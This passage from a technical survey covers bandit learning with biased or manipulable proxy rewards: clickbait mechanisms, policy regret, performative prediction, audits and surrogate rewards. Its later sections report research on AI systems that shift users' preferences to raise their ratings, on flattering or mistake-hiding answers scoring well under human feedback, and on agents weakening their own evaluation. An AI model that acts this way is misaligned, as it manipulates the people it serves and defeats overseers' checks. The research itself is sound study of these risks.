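| Continuous | Thompson sampling in batches | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{1/3}$ |

The regret rates match those for unbiased ratings, but payments now grow faster than log T because a platform that forgets old ratings has to keep buying new ones.

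In one experiment, two arms with mean rewards of 0.99 and 0.01 swapped means once in 5,000 rounds. Regret averaged about 275 for UCB1, 135 for the sliding window and 143 for discounting, while payments averaged 42, 53 and 64 respectively. Chakraborty and Chen chose the settings of the two forgetting methods to minimise regret in these same problems, which gives those methods an advantage in the comparison.

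The rate for discounted UCB is less certain than the table suggests. The proof's bound on an arm's total bias grows in proportion to its number of plays, so the bound on its average bias doesn't shrink with more plays. The argument therefore seems to require l to be small compared with the gap. With a memory of 1,000 rounds and a gap of 0.1, l would have to be below about 0.013. A tighter bound on the bias might remove this condition, because the arm's current bonus still limits each payment.

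*Incentivized Lipschitz Bandits* (Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to infinitely many products by assuming that similar products have similar rewards. The platform picks a finite grid of representative products and runs UCB on those. Regret and payments are both of order $T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}$ up to logarithms, where d is the number of dimensions along which products vary. This is $T^{2/3}$ for one dimension and $T^{4/5}$ for three. If rewards also depend on the customer, d includes the dimensions that describe customers.

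### Making clickbait unprofitable

Limited budgets and shrinking payments both keep the total bias small. A headline writer has no such limit, because rewriting a headline takes almost no effort and can mislead every later visitor. The total inflation therefore grows in proportion to T.

Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues (2023) design an algorithm for this case in *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation*. The learner first announces its algorithm. Each arm then chooses a fixed click rate s, aiming to collect as many clicks as possible. In each round, the learner observes whether the visitor clicks. Only after a click, it also observes a reward whose mean μ the arm can't change, which on a news site could be the reader's satisfaction. The learner therefore observes a true measure of quality as well as the clicks that the arms manipulate.

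In their main example, the learner's benefit from showing an arm is

$$u(s,\mu) = s\mu - \lambda(s-\mu)^2$$

The first term rewards satisfying clicks, and the second penalises a mismatch between the headline's appeal and its quality. For λ = 5, the best click rate is 1.1μ, so the learner does best when headlines oversell slightly.

Knowing every arm's quality and click rate isn't enough to get this outcome. Suppose the best arm has a μ of 0.8 and the runner-up 0.7. If the learner always shows the arm with the highest μ, the best arm can raise its click rate from 0.88 to 1 and still be shown every round. The benefit per round then falls from 0.672 to 0.6, a loss of 720 over 10,000 rounds. A learner that always shows the arm with the highest benefit does no better, because the runner-up can offer at most about 0.515, which is below the 0.6 the best arm provides at a click rate of 1. A closer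 competitor would force the best arm to choose a somewhat lower click rate.

Kleine Buening and colleagues' algorithm, UCB-S, gives the arms a reason to be honest by threatening to drop them.

1. It shows the remaining arm with the highest optimistic estimate of post-click reward. A higher click rate doesn't improve an arm's position.
2. It keeps a confidence interval for each arm's click rate and another for its post-click reward.
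3. If no click rate in the first interval would be desirable for any reward in the second, it drops the arm permanently.
4. If it has dropped every arm, it picks among all of them at random until the end.

An arm with the desired click rate survives with probability at least 1 − 1/T². Other arms can exaggerate only as much as the learner's uncertainty allows. This uncertainty shrinks the more an arm is played, so the best arms, which are played most, have to be the most honest. In every Nash equilibrium, their click rates are within order $\sqrt{K\log T/T}$ of the desired rate. Worse arms may exaggerate in proportion to their gap, but the learner seldom plays them. Regret is of order $\sqrt{KT\log T}$ in every equilibrium, and no mechanism can do better than order $\sqrt{KT}$ on all problems, even in its most favourable equilibrium.

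The theorem assumes that the arms reach an equilibrium, so Kleine Buening and colleagues also simulated arms that learn by trial and error. Four arms with post-click means between 0.675 and 0.75 started with click rates of 1 and adjusted them after each of 20 runs of 50,000 rounds. Under UCB-S, the best arm settled close to the desired rate, and worse arms exaggerated more. Under ordinary UCB, all four arms kept click rates close to 1. UCB-S had higher regret than UCB at first, because it dropped overselling arms and then chose at random, but its regret fell well below UCB's once the arms had adapted.

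The guarantee requires each arm to keep the same click rate throughout a run, so it doesn't cover a writer who starts with an honest headline and exaggerates it later. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave such adaptive arms as an open question.

### Checking descriptions against results

Sellers can also misdescribe what they sell to mislead a learner that predicts rewards from features. *Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits* (2024) studies this case. In each round, every arm reports its features, and the report may be false. The learner chooses an arm and observes a genuine reward, which depends on the arm's true features. The learner never sees those true features.

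The paper's mechanism estimates a separate set of weights for each arm instead of widening the confidence intervals, which is the usual defence against corrupted data. It also keeps two running totals for each arm. The first is a pessimistic prediction of the arm's rewards based on its reports, and the second is an optimistic estimate based on the rewards it actually delivered. If the first total exceeds the second, the learner permanently drops the arm, a punishment that game theorists call a grim trigger.

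An arm can misreport often and substantially without setting off the trigger, as long as it doesn't promise more than it delivers. The test also assumes that sellers can't influence the rewards. A seller who could inflate both the ratings and the description would pass it.

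## What happens when the learner's own choices change the reward?

Strategic arms change the reward deliberately, but a learner can also change it just by acting, as when readers tire of the teasers a site keeps showing. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) calls change caused by a system's own deployment "endogenous non-stationarity". Ordinary regret takes the changed rewards as given, so it can fail to count large losses.

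Suppose arm 1 gives a reward of 0.5 and arm 2 gives 0.6, but choosing arm 2 lowers both rewards by 0.3 in the next round. A learner that always chooses arm 2 gets 0.6 once and 0.3 from then on, or about 3,000 over 10,000 rounds. It would get 5,000 by always choosing arm 1. The learner still has no ordinary regret, because arm 1 would have given only 0.2 in each of those later rounds.

In any round, arm 2 gives 0.1 more reward than arm 1, so ordinary regret is 0.1 times the number of plays of arm 1. Each play of arm 2 also lowers the next round's reward by 0.3. Compared with always choosing arm 1, the learner therefore loses 0.2 for every play of arm 2, so no algorithm can keep both this loss and ordinary regret small.

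Exp3 keeps its ordinary regret low even in adaptive environments. With two arms and a million rounds, its regret is at most about 3,100, so in this example it chooses arm 1 at most about 31,000 times on average. It therefore earns at least 193,000 less than if it had always chosen arm 1.

### Policy regret

Let $r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ be the reward in round t, written as a function of every choice up to that round. Ordinary regret is

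$$\max_a\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\right]$$

and policy regret is

$$\max_a\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a,\dots,a) - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\right]$$

Ordinary regret replaces only the learner's current choice, while policy regret also replaces its past choices. The two are therefore the same in an oblivious environment, where past choices don't affect the reward. In the example, always choosing arm 2 has a policy regret of about 2,000, while always choosing arm 1 has a policy regret of essentially zero and an ordinary regret of 1,000.

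Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm has sublinear policy regret in every adaptive environment. For any algorithm, some environment penalizes the arm it is most likely to choose in round 1. If the algorithm chooses that arm, all rewards from round 2 on are 0; otherwise they are all 1. With two arms, the algorithm chooses the penalized arm with probability at least 1/2, so its expected policy regret is at least about half the horizon. Its ordinary regret is zero, because all arms give the same reward in every round. More exploration doesn't help, since the algorithm can't undo its first choice.

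They also describe an environment that copies Exp3's calculations and sets each arm's loss to the probability Exp3 would currently give it. Exp3 ends up choosing evenly among the arms, so with two arms it loses 1/2 per round. A learner that always chose the same arm would have an average loss that goes to zero.

### Playing in blocks

Low policy regret is possible if the environment has limited memory. An environment is m-memory-bounded if the reward depends only on the current choice and the previous m choices. In the example with payments of 0.5 and 0.6, m is 1. Arora and colleagues convert an ordinary algorithm such as Exp3 into one with low policy regret as follows.

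1. At the start of each block of τ rounds, Exp3 draws an arm.
2. The learner plays that arm for the whole block.
3. Exp3 receives the block's average reward as a single observation.

After the first m rounds of a block, the environment's memory contains only the current arm, so the remaining rewards are the same as under constant play of that arm. With blocks of 20 rounds, arm 1 averages at least 0.485 and arm 2 at most 0.315, so the rewards Exp3 receives now rank the arms correctly.

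If the original algorithm has regret of at most R(J) over J rounds, the policy regret of the block version is at most

$$\tau R(T/\tau) + \frac{mT}{\tau} + \tau$$

Longer blocks contain a smaller share of distorted rounds but give Exp3 fewer observations. The best block length is of order $T^{1/3}$, and policy regret is then at most about

$$(m+1)(7K\ln K)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$$

For the two arms in the example, this guarantee is about 42,700 over a million rounds, compared with the 200,000 lost by always choosing arm 2. Over 10,000 rounds, it is about 1,980, hardly better than the 2,000 lost by always choosing arm 2.

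The learner doesn't need to know m, as long as the blocks are longer than m. If it knows m, it can ignore the first m rewards of each block, which reduces the factor m + 1 to roughly the cube root of m. The method can also handle some drift if Exp3.S replaces Exp3. It then competes with the best sequence of arms with a fixed number of switches, and the rate is still $T^{2/3}$ up to logarithms.

No algorithm can improve on the $T^{2/3}$ rate in general. Dekel and colleagues (2014) proved this lower bound for environments that penalize the learner for switching arms, according to *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018).

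The 2018 paper also claims that in some environments with a short memory, a player can't have both low ordinary regret and low policy regret. In its example, the reward is 1/2 for playing the same action three times in a row, 1 for changing actions after two equal plays, and 0 for any action if the last two differed. This example doesn't quite work, because a player who alternates between two actions, playing each twice in a row, averages 1/2 and has no regret of either kind. The claim is still true, since the arms with rewards of 0.5 and 0.6 make it impossible to have both.

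The same paper shows that the conflict disappears if the environment is another player who learns gradually. If both players use algorithms that have low ordinary regret and react only slightly to the opponent's last m actions, as Exp3 does, both also have low policy regret. However, its definition of policy regret replaces only the learner's last m choices, and the result for Exp3 needs m to be small compared with $\sqrt T$, so the result doesn't cover habits that readers form over the whole horizon.

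### Influence that fades

A reader's tastes don't forget everything after exactly m headlines. Hwang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Block Optimism for Nonstationary Bandits with Latent Linear Dynamics*, study a learner whose actions move a hidden state, such as those tastes:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t, \qquad r_t = u_t^\top C x_t + z_t$$

The action $u_t$ is a list of p numbers, such as the features of a headline. The vector $x_t$ is the hidden state, and $w_t$ and $z_t$ are noise. The learner sees only the reward $r_t$ and doesn't know the matrices A, B and C. The reward depends on how well the action suits the state that earlier actions have created.

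Hwang and colleagues assume that the state is stable, meaning that an action's influence after h rounds is at most a constant times $\rho^h$, for some ρ below 1. The learner can then ignore actions more than m rounds old. If m is $\log T / (2\log(1/\rho))$, the error is of order $1/\sqrt T$ per round and $\sqrt T$ over all T rounds. For a million rounds, m is about 6 if ρ is 0.3 and about 135 if ρ is 0.95.

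The algorithm plans each block of actions in advance by choosing the sequence with the highest optimistic reward estimate, as UCB does for single arms. It ignores the first m rewards of the block and uses the others to update its estimates. Its regret is of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. The previous method for this model explored at random and then committed to a plan, with regret of order $T^{2/3}$.

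Fading influence lets the learner treat each block almost as a separate problem, but that alone doesn't explain the faster rate. If an adversary sets the rewards, an environment with a memory of one round can still force regret of order $T^{2/3}$, and the earlier block method gets only one observation per block. In Hwang and colleagues' model, the same linear rule generates all the rewards, so every round after the first $m$ in a block provides evidence about the same $p^2m$ unknown quantities. The learner can also use these quantities to predict the rewards of sequences it hasn't tried.

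The benchmark is the best sequence of actions fixed in advance, which is more demanding than the best single action. For example, if readers tire of teasers but recover, the best sequence may alternate between teasers and plain headlines.

The guarantee requires very long horizons when influence fades slowly. In one of the paper's simulations, where p = 3 and ρ = 0.95, the recommended block contains usable rewards only if the horizon exceeds about eight million rounds. The simulation instead set m to 8, although up to 66% of an action's influence can remain after eight rounds. The algorithm still collected more reward than the older method.

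The theorem also assumes that the learner can find the best block exactly. This simulation has eight possible actions and blocks of 44 rounds, so there are about $5 \times 10^{39}$ blocks to search. Hwang and colleagues suggest approximate search, but their guarantee doesn't cover it.

### Change from outside and change from deployment

Readers' tastes can shift because of what the site shows them and also for unrelated reasons. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, separate the two in a model of prediction. Performative prediction is the study of predictions that affect what they predict, as when a forecast of house prices moves the prices. If θ stands for the deployed model's parameters, the data in round t come from

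$$\mathcal{D}_t(\theta) = (1-\alpha_t)\,\mathcal{D}(\theta) + \alpha_t P_t$$

Here $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the population's response to the model, $P_t$ is a distribution that changes for outside reasons, and $\alpha_t$ is the outside share.

Suppose a site displays a forecast θ of the share of visitors who will click, and higher forecasts attract more clicks, so that the actual share is 0.2 + 0.5θ. If the site starts with a forecast of 0.2 and keeps retraining on the latest data, its forecast rises to 0.3, then 0.35, and approaches 0.4. A model that forecasts 0.4 is called performatively stable because its forecast is correct given its own effect on clicks.

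Now suppose that half the visitors never see the forecast and click at a rate of 0.2. The overall share is then 0.2 + 0.25θ, and the stable forecast is about 0.27. Each retraining removes three quarters of the remaining error instead of half. But if these visitors' click rate rises to 0.4, the stable forecast also rises to 0.4, and the site has to retrain to approach it.

Lee and Zrnic prove this in general. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the current stable model by at most

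$$\frac{(1-\alpha_t)\,\epsilon\,\beta}{\mu}$$

where ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model, β how strongly the gradient of the loss responds to the data, and μ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. If this factor stays below 1, regret against the stable models is at most a constant times one plus the total distance that the stable model moves. A larger outside share therefore makes retraining more likely to settle, but it adds regret if the outside data keep shifting.

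Their simulation of credit scoring shows both effects. Applicants adjust some of their features to get a better score, while another group doesn't respond to the model. When this second group changed at random each round, regret was lower if its share shrank quickly. When the group stayed the same, regret was lower if its share was larger.

A stable model has the lowest loss on the data it has produced, much as an arm with no ordinary regret is best on the rewards the learner has produced. Another model might have a lower loss once its own effect on the data is included. The performatively optimal model has the lowest loss by this measure and corresponds to the benchmark in policy regret. To find it, the learner has to test how people respond, for example by deploying two slightly different models in each round.

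If the loss, including the model's own effect, is convex, regret is then of order

$$d\sqrt T\,(1 + \text{distance the optimal model moves})$$

where d is the number of parameters. With one model and one observation per round, the rate is $\sqrt d\,T^{3/4}$ times the same factor. Both bounds are useful only if the optimal model moves little in total.

The analysis separates two sources of change, but retraining alone doesn't reveal which part of a shift the site caused.

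### When the learner can change the evaluator

If the reward measures something the designers want, a learner should account for how its actions affect future rewards. The situation is different when the reward is a person's judgement that the learner can change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* by adding the person's changing "cognitive state" $\theta_t$, which covers preferences, beliefs and moods, to an ordinary Markov decision process. The reward function $R_{\theta_t}$ depends on this state, which the AI's actions can alter.

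In one of their examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them and rates the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further one at +100. If the system leaves him alone for a round, he returns to his original views.

A natural objective is to maximise the sum of Bob's ratings, $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}$, where he rates each round by his preferences at the time. Over ten rounds, showing him conspiracy theories every time scores 800. Carroll and colleagues find that this policy is the best one for any horizon longer than two rounds. They argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly the same objective, because each click reflects the user's state at that moment.

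The example also fits the earlier model of a bandit with a memory of one round. A learner that never shows Bob a conspiracy theory has no ordinary regret, because in his original state he would rate one at −100. But always showing them earns nearly 100 per round, so a learner with sublinear policy regret, such as the block method, must show them in almost every round. If the designers regard Bob's original judgement as the true reward, each later rating has a proxy error of 200, caused by the learner.

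Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each.

| Objective | Judgement that counts | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's judgement in each round | Changing the person can raise later ratings |
| Final reward | The judgement at the end | Earlier objections don't count |
| Initial reward | The judgement at the start | It can lock in old preferences |
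| Natural shifts | The judgement the person would have had without the AI | It can't improve on natural development and may still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time judgement, with influence forbidden | It may permit little beyond inaction |
| Myopic reward | The judgement in the current round only | Influence can pay off immediately |
| Privileged reward | One judgement the designers consider correct | The designers have to decide which one |
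| Unambiguous benefit | Every judgement the person could reach | Often only inaction qualifies |

With the final-reward objective, showing Bob a conspiracy theory is optimal even in a single round, because he rates it after it has changed him. The usual way of training chatbots on human feedback is similar. People judge an answer after reading it, so a flattering answer, or one whose mistakes are hidden, can score well.

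Judging everything by the person's initial preferences doesn't remove the problem, because if Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, this objective favours keeping him one. It can also favour changing someone against their later wishes. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. An AI that maximises his initial reward pushes him to become a poet and keeps him one.

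Longer horizons can make influence more attractive. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of problems with two reward functions and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the person's average rating per round can be higher after the change than under any policy that avoids it, influence is optimal once the horizon is long enough. If the change lowers total ratings by 100 at first but adds 0.1 per round afterwards, the gain makes up for the initial loss after 1,000 rounds.

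However, shortening the horizon can encourage other kinds of influence. Clickbait may raise today's clicks but make users distrust the site tomorrow, and only a learner whose objective includes tomorrow's clicks has an incentive to avoid it.

The unambiguous-benefit objective allows a policy only if it scores at least as high as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. Among those policies, it selects one that can't be improved under one reward function without doing worse under another. This would permit teaching or therapy that the person endorses both before and after, but in Bob's case it permits only leaving him alone.

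These examples are deliberately simple and assume the designers know all the reward functions and how they change. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can describe influence most people would welcome, so designers can't always tell from the model alone which judgement should count.

### Could an agent weaken its own evaluation?

An agent might also make its work harder to judge. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) model an agent with a fixed amount of effort and an evaluator that checks only some aspects of its work. They prove that the agent neglects the unchecked aspects. They also conjecture that above some level of capability, an agent will spend some of its effort making the evaluation less effective, for example by producing work too complicated to check.

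The reasoning is that extra effort on quality has diminishing returns, while the gain from weakening the evaluation grows with capability. If so, a more capable agent may serve its designers worse over some range of capability. Wang and Huang present both ideas as conjectures. They haven't shown in general that the net benefit of weakening the evaluation rises steadily with capability, and they assume that more capable agents are harder to evaluate.

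In the part of the model with proofs, each aspect the evaluator checks adds to the agent's payoff, so weakening the evaluation would lower that payoff. The conjecture therefore requires the agent to gain something else from escaping scrutiny, and the paper doesn't fully specify what.

### Choosing rewards for agents still in training

Designers can respond by changing the rewards as the agents change. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) train two language models together: a solver that answers questions and an auditor that decides whether to flag the answers. A bandit algorithm chooses the rewards for both.

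In a simple version of this game with fixed rewards, a larger penalty for bad answers doesn't make them rarer at equilibrium, because their share depends only on the auditor's rewards. Instead, the auditor checks less, because it checks just often enough to cancel the solver's gain from giving a bad answer. If that gain is 1 and the solver loses 4 when caught, the auditor checks a quarter of the answers. If the loss is 10, it checks a tenth. Training isn't guaranteed to settle at this equilibrium.

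In their method, each arm is a set of rewards and penalties. The two models train on the chosen set for a while, and the bandit then receives an estimate of how well their behaviour serves the designers. In a small simulation, a correct answer that the auditor leaves alone is worth 1, a wrong answer it catches is worth 0.5, and a wrong answer it misses is worth −1. Several bandit algorithms reached similar values, and Thompson sampling reached them earliest.

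Agarwal and colleagues report that the language model Qwen2.5-7B produced up to 52% fewer hallucinations on programming tasks with their method than with their best baseline. On a separate programming benchmark, it produced 32% fewer than with a fixed reward for right or wrong answers.

These are experimental results, and the standard regret guarantees don't cover this use of a bandit. Each choice of rewards has a lasting effect on the two models, so the value of an arm can depend on all the earlier choices. Discounting old results may help a bandit track these changes, but its usual regret bounds assume that the learner doesn't cause them. The method also depends on what the bandit observes. In the simulation, its reward takes into account whether each answer was really correct, so a solver that fools the auditor lowers the bandit's reward.

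## How much does occasional access to the true reward restore?

An audit is a costly observation of the true reward, such as a survey that asks a reader whether an article was worth their time. Suppose the true means of two headlines differ by Δ, and the site audits each headline n times and ignores the clicks. The worse headline comes out ahead only if the difference between the two totals falls short of its expected value, nΔ, by at least nΔ. The totals contain 2n independent rewards between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality gives

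$$P(\text{wrong order}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{2(n\Delta)^2}{2n}\right) = e^{-n\Delta^2}$$

For 95% confidence, n must be ln 20/Δ². For a gap of 0.1, that is about 300 audits of each headline. This bound is conservative, and a normal approximation gives about 135. A gap of 0.01 requires a hundred times as many. The proxy's error doesn't appear in the calculation, so the number is the same however misleading the clicks are. Without noise, one audit can be enough. In the example where arm 2's signal jumps from 0 to 1, auditing arm 2 once after the jump would show whether the improvement was real.

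A 5% chance of error still means linear regret, because a site that settles on the wrong headline stays there. The expected loss is 0.05 × 0.1 per visitor, or 5,000 over a million visitors. Reducing the chance of error to one in a million takes about 1,380 audits of each headline, and showing the worse headline during those audits loses about 138. For a fixed gap, the number of audits therefore needs to grow only like log T.

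If the gap may be arbitrarily small, the achievable regret with B audits is of order $T\sqrt{K/B}$. *Constrained Feedback Learning for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (Li and Li, 2025) credits this result to Efroni and colleagues (2021). Auditing 1% of rounds rather than all multiplies the regret by ten. The regret stays sublinear in T as long as the number of audits keeps growing with T, even if the share of rounds audited shrinks toward zero.

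### When the true reward drifts

An audit measures the true reward at one moment. If readers' tastes drift, the site has to keep auditing, because old audits may not reflect current tastes. If only the proxy error drifts, old audits still rank the headlines correctly, but any click-rate corrections based on them go out of date.

The audits must also cover arms that the learner no longer favours. Suppose a site shows every reader a headline that satisfies 60% of them. Its audits won't reveal that a neglected headline has improved from 50% to 70%. To detect the change, the site has to show the neglected headline to some visitors and audit them, which loses an average of 0.1 satisfied readers per showing while that headline is worse. A site that audits 1% of its visitors and splits the audits evenly needs 60,000 visitors to collect 300 audits of each headline. If the headlines swap places every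 50,000 visitors, the site can't collect enough audits to rank them reliably before the ranking changes.

Li and Li work out how much regret this causes. In their model, the learner picks an arm in each round and decides whether to observe its reward, which it may do at most B times. The arms' means can change by a total of V. The rate follows from the same comparison of errors as for a sliding window. A window of τ rounds now contains only τB/T audits, so noise costs about $T\sqrt{KT/(B\tau)}$, while outdated audits still cost about τV. With the best window, the total is of order

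$$\frac{K^{1/3}V^{1/3}\,T}{B^{1/3}}$$

Li and Li prove that no algorithm can do better than this order in the worst case. In their hard example, the best arm changes at regular intervals. A learner that uses many audits in one interval has too few left for the next, and one that spreads its audits thinly can't identify the best arm in any interval.

| Audits in 1,000,000 rounds | Order of regret, fixed rewards | Order of regret, V = 10 |
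|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 21,500 |
| 100,000 | 3,160 | 46,400 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 31,600 | 215,000 |

The table leaves out constants, logarithms and the number of arms. Halving the regret takes eight times as many audits when rewards drift, but only four times as many when they are fixed. If the drift never slows down, auditing a fixed share of rounds leaves a constant average loss. With a drift of 10 per million rounds and audits in a tenth of rounds, that loss is on the order of 0.046 per round.

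Their algorithm, HyQue, matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors without knowing V. It adapts the MASTER method, which runs long and short copies of a base algorithm (here UCB1), by dividing a limited number of audits among the copies.

1. Each copy begins with a batch of audited rounds, which make up roughly a share B/(2T) of its total.
2. In its remaining rounds, the copy plays the arms in the same proportions as in the batch. If it chose an arm in 20 of 50 audited rounds, it now chooses that arm 40% of the time.
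3. New short copies keep taking over from longer ones. Since each starts with audits, a long stretch without any is unlikely.
4. If the learner has used fewer audits than an even pace would allow, it adds more.

The proof requires B to grow faster than $T^{3/4}$ (about 32,000 for a million rounds) and V to be at most $\sqrt B/K$. The learner must also be given B in advance.

HyQue has no proxy and learns nothing between audits. The lower bound would be the same for a learner whose proxy gives no information about the true reward, but an informative proxy might make each audit more useful.

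### Using the proxy to reduce noise

A proxy can be badly biased and still help, provided that it varies with the true reward from visitor to visitor. Ji, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards*, use predictions from a machine-learning model in this way. Whenever the learner plays an arm, it observes both the true reward and the model's prediction, which they call a surrogate reward. It also has a pool of N predictions per arm, made in advance for other people from the same population. After n plays, it estimates the arm's mean as

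$$\hat\mu = \bar R - \lambda\left(\bar S_{\text{online}} - \bar S_{\text{pool}}\right)$$

where $\bar R$ is the average true reward, and the two $\bar S$ terms are the average predictions for the n people who saw the arm and for the pool. The weight λ is the slope from regressing true rewards on predictions, times N/(n + N).

Suppose 55% of the visitors who saw a headline were satisfied, while the model predicted 80% for those visitors and 76% for the pool. The higher prediction suggests that those visitors were a little easier to please than usual, so with λ = 0.5 the learner lowers its estimate by half the 4-point difference, from 55% to 53%. The model is far too optimistic, but its bias raises both predicted averages and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

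The predictions can help even if they don't differ between arms. A model that predicts only how easily each visitor is pleased can't rank the headlines, but it can correct for some of the chance differences between the visitors who saw each one.

The algorithm, MLA-UCB, plays each arm four times and then always plays the arm with the highest corrected average plus a bonus. The bonus comes from Student's t-distribution and depends mainly on the variation in true rewards that the predictions leave unexplained. If ρ is the correlation between prediction and true reward, a share 1 − ρ² of the variance remains. When both are normally distributed and the pool is at least of order $(\log T)^{4/3}$, expected regret is at most

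$$\sum_{k\ne k^*}\frac{2\Delta_k\log T}{\log\left(1+\dfrac{\Delta_k^2}{\sigma_k^2(1-\rho_k^2)}\right)} + O\big((\log T)^{5/6}\big)$$

where $\Delta_k$ is arm k's gap and $\sigma_k$ the standard deviation of its true reward. The algorithm doesn't need to know the variances, the correlation or the bias. No algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than every power of T can improve on the first term. For a gap of half a standard deviation and 1,000 rounds, that term is about 31 standard deviations per arm if the predictions are useless and about 17 if ρ² is 0.5. For small gaps, it is nearly proportional to 1 − ρ².

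Ji and colleagues first tested the algorithm on five simulated arms whose surrogate means ranked the best arm last. Over 1,000 rounds, regret fell roughly linearly as ρ² rose, and with at least 500 predictions per arm in the pool, MLA-UCB beat ordinary UCB whenever ρ² exceeded 0.1. About 1,000 predictions per arm were enough for the full benefit. When a linear model failed to predict a highly nonlinear reward, MLA-UCB did about as well as ordinary UCB.

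The correlations were much lower on real data. In one test, the arms were three commercial language models from 2024, and the reward was the share of exam questions they answered correctly. The surrogate was whether a free model, Llama 3.1 70B, got the same questions right, which indicates how hard they are. The average ρ² was 0.146. In another test, the learner recommended one of 20 videos from KuaiRec, a dataset in which nearly all of 1,411 users watched nearly all of 3,327 videos. The reward was the share of the video that the user watched, and ρ² was 0.073. The surrogates reduced regret roughly in proportion to ρ², by something like 15% in the first test and 7% in the second.

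MLA-UCB observes the true reward in every round, so it doesn't show how to learn with only occasional audits. It also needs the pool to match the people who now see the arms. If someone inflates an arm's surrogate after the site has built its pool, the formula lowers the arm's estimate, as if the increase came from a lucky draw of visitors. Inflation therefore can't help an arm, but a rival could use it to make a good arm look worse.

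### Seeing the proxy before deciding whether to audit

A proxy that is available every round can also help a learner decide which rounds to audit. In *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward* (Lee and Kosorok, 2026), the learner chooses an action, sees the proxy, and then decides whether to observe the true outcome, which it can do in up to B of T rounds.

The paper shows the value of seeing the surrogate before deciding whether to observe the true outcome, using an example in which the surrogate doesn't indicate which of two actions is better. In each round, the surrogate is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, whatever the learner does. If it is 0, the true outcome is 1/2 for both actions. If it is 1, the better action gives an outcome of 1 and the other gives 0. The learner can therefore save its observations for rounds where the surrogate is 1, just as the site could survey only the few readers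 who have an opinion about the headlines if it could identify them in advance.

A learner that sees the surrogate before deciding whether to observe the true reward can wait until the surrogate is 1. Observing the true reward in that round permanently identifies the better action. Until then, the learner guesses and loses q/2 per round on average. The wait averages at most 1/q rounds, so the expected regret is at most 1/2 for any horizon.

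A learner that has to decide before seeing the surrogate wastes most of its budget. Each audit is informative only with probability q, so B audits yield at most qB informative outcomes on average. If q is 1/(2B), the learner has at least an even chance of getting none, in which case it guesses throughout. Its worst-case regret is therefore at least

$$\frac{qT}{2}(1-qB) = \frac{T}{8B}$$

With 100 audits in a million rounds, that is 1,250, compared with 1/2 for the learner that looks first. The example is tailored to the budget, because q shrinks as B grows.

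Lee and Kosorok also give a general algorithm, the Audited Surrogate Bandit, which learns the best of N given policies. Each policy is a rule for choosing an action from what the learner knows about the visitor.

1. The learner draws an action from a weighted mixture of the policies, with some extra exploration.
2. It sets a provisional audit probability according to how much the outcome matters for comparing the policies. If they all recommend the same action, an audit can't separate them.
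3. After seeing the surrogate, it raises the probability if the true outcome is still hard to predict and lowers it if not.
4. It updates the policies' weights using a corrected outcome.

The corrected outcome is

$$\Phi = h + \frac{Q}{\rho}(Y-h)$$

where h is the outcome predicted from the surrogate, Y is the true outcome, ρ here is the audit probability, and Q is 1 if the learner audits and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose h is 0.7, the true outcome is 0.4 and ρ is 0.1. Without an audit the learner records 0.7, and with one it records 0.7 − 10 × 0.3 = −2.3. On average it records 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.1 × 2.3 = 0.4, which is correct. A bad prediction makes the record noisier but doesn't bias it.

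With high probability, regret against the best of the N policies is of order

$$\sqrt{KT\log N}\left(1+\sqrt{T/B}\right)$$

up to logarithms. The guarantee doesn't require the surrogate to predict anything correctly. The correction works separately in each round, so it should also hold when the proxy's error drifts, provided that the true mean for a given visitor and action stays fixed. The algorithm normally keeps the audit probability above a floor that it sets before seeing the surrogate, so an arm can't escape audits just by producing a reassuring surrogate. However, a lower bound shows that the factor $\sqrt{T/B}$ is unavoidable in the worst case, even for learners that see the surrogate first.

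In simulations with eight actions, 256 policies, 100,000 rounds and 3,000 audits, the algorithm had much lower regret than versions that ignored either the policies' disagreement or the remaining uncertainty. It also beat auditing at random and using all the audits at the start. In a test on KuaiRec, the true reward was the share of the video watched, and the surrogate was whether the user watched for more than seven seconds. Adjusting the audit probability after seeing the surrogate helped most when the learner could audit 4–8% of rounds. With fewer audits, the initial phase used most of them, and with many more, the choice of which rounds to audit mattered less.

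### Repairing a proxy with comparisons

Designers may prefer to correct the proxy itself. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, do this for reinforcement learning, using human comparisons as audits. The designers supply a proxy reward function and a reference policy, which may be mediocre. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, adds a learned correction to the proxy:

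1. Train a policy on the current reward function.
2. Ask a person to compare runs of this policy with runs of the reference policy.
3. Fit the correction to all the comparisons so far, and repeat.

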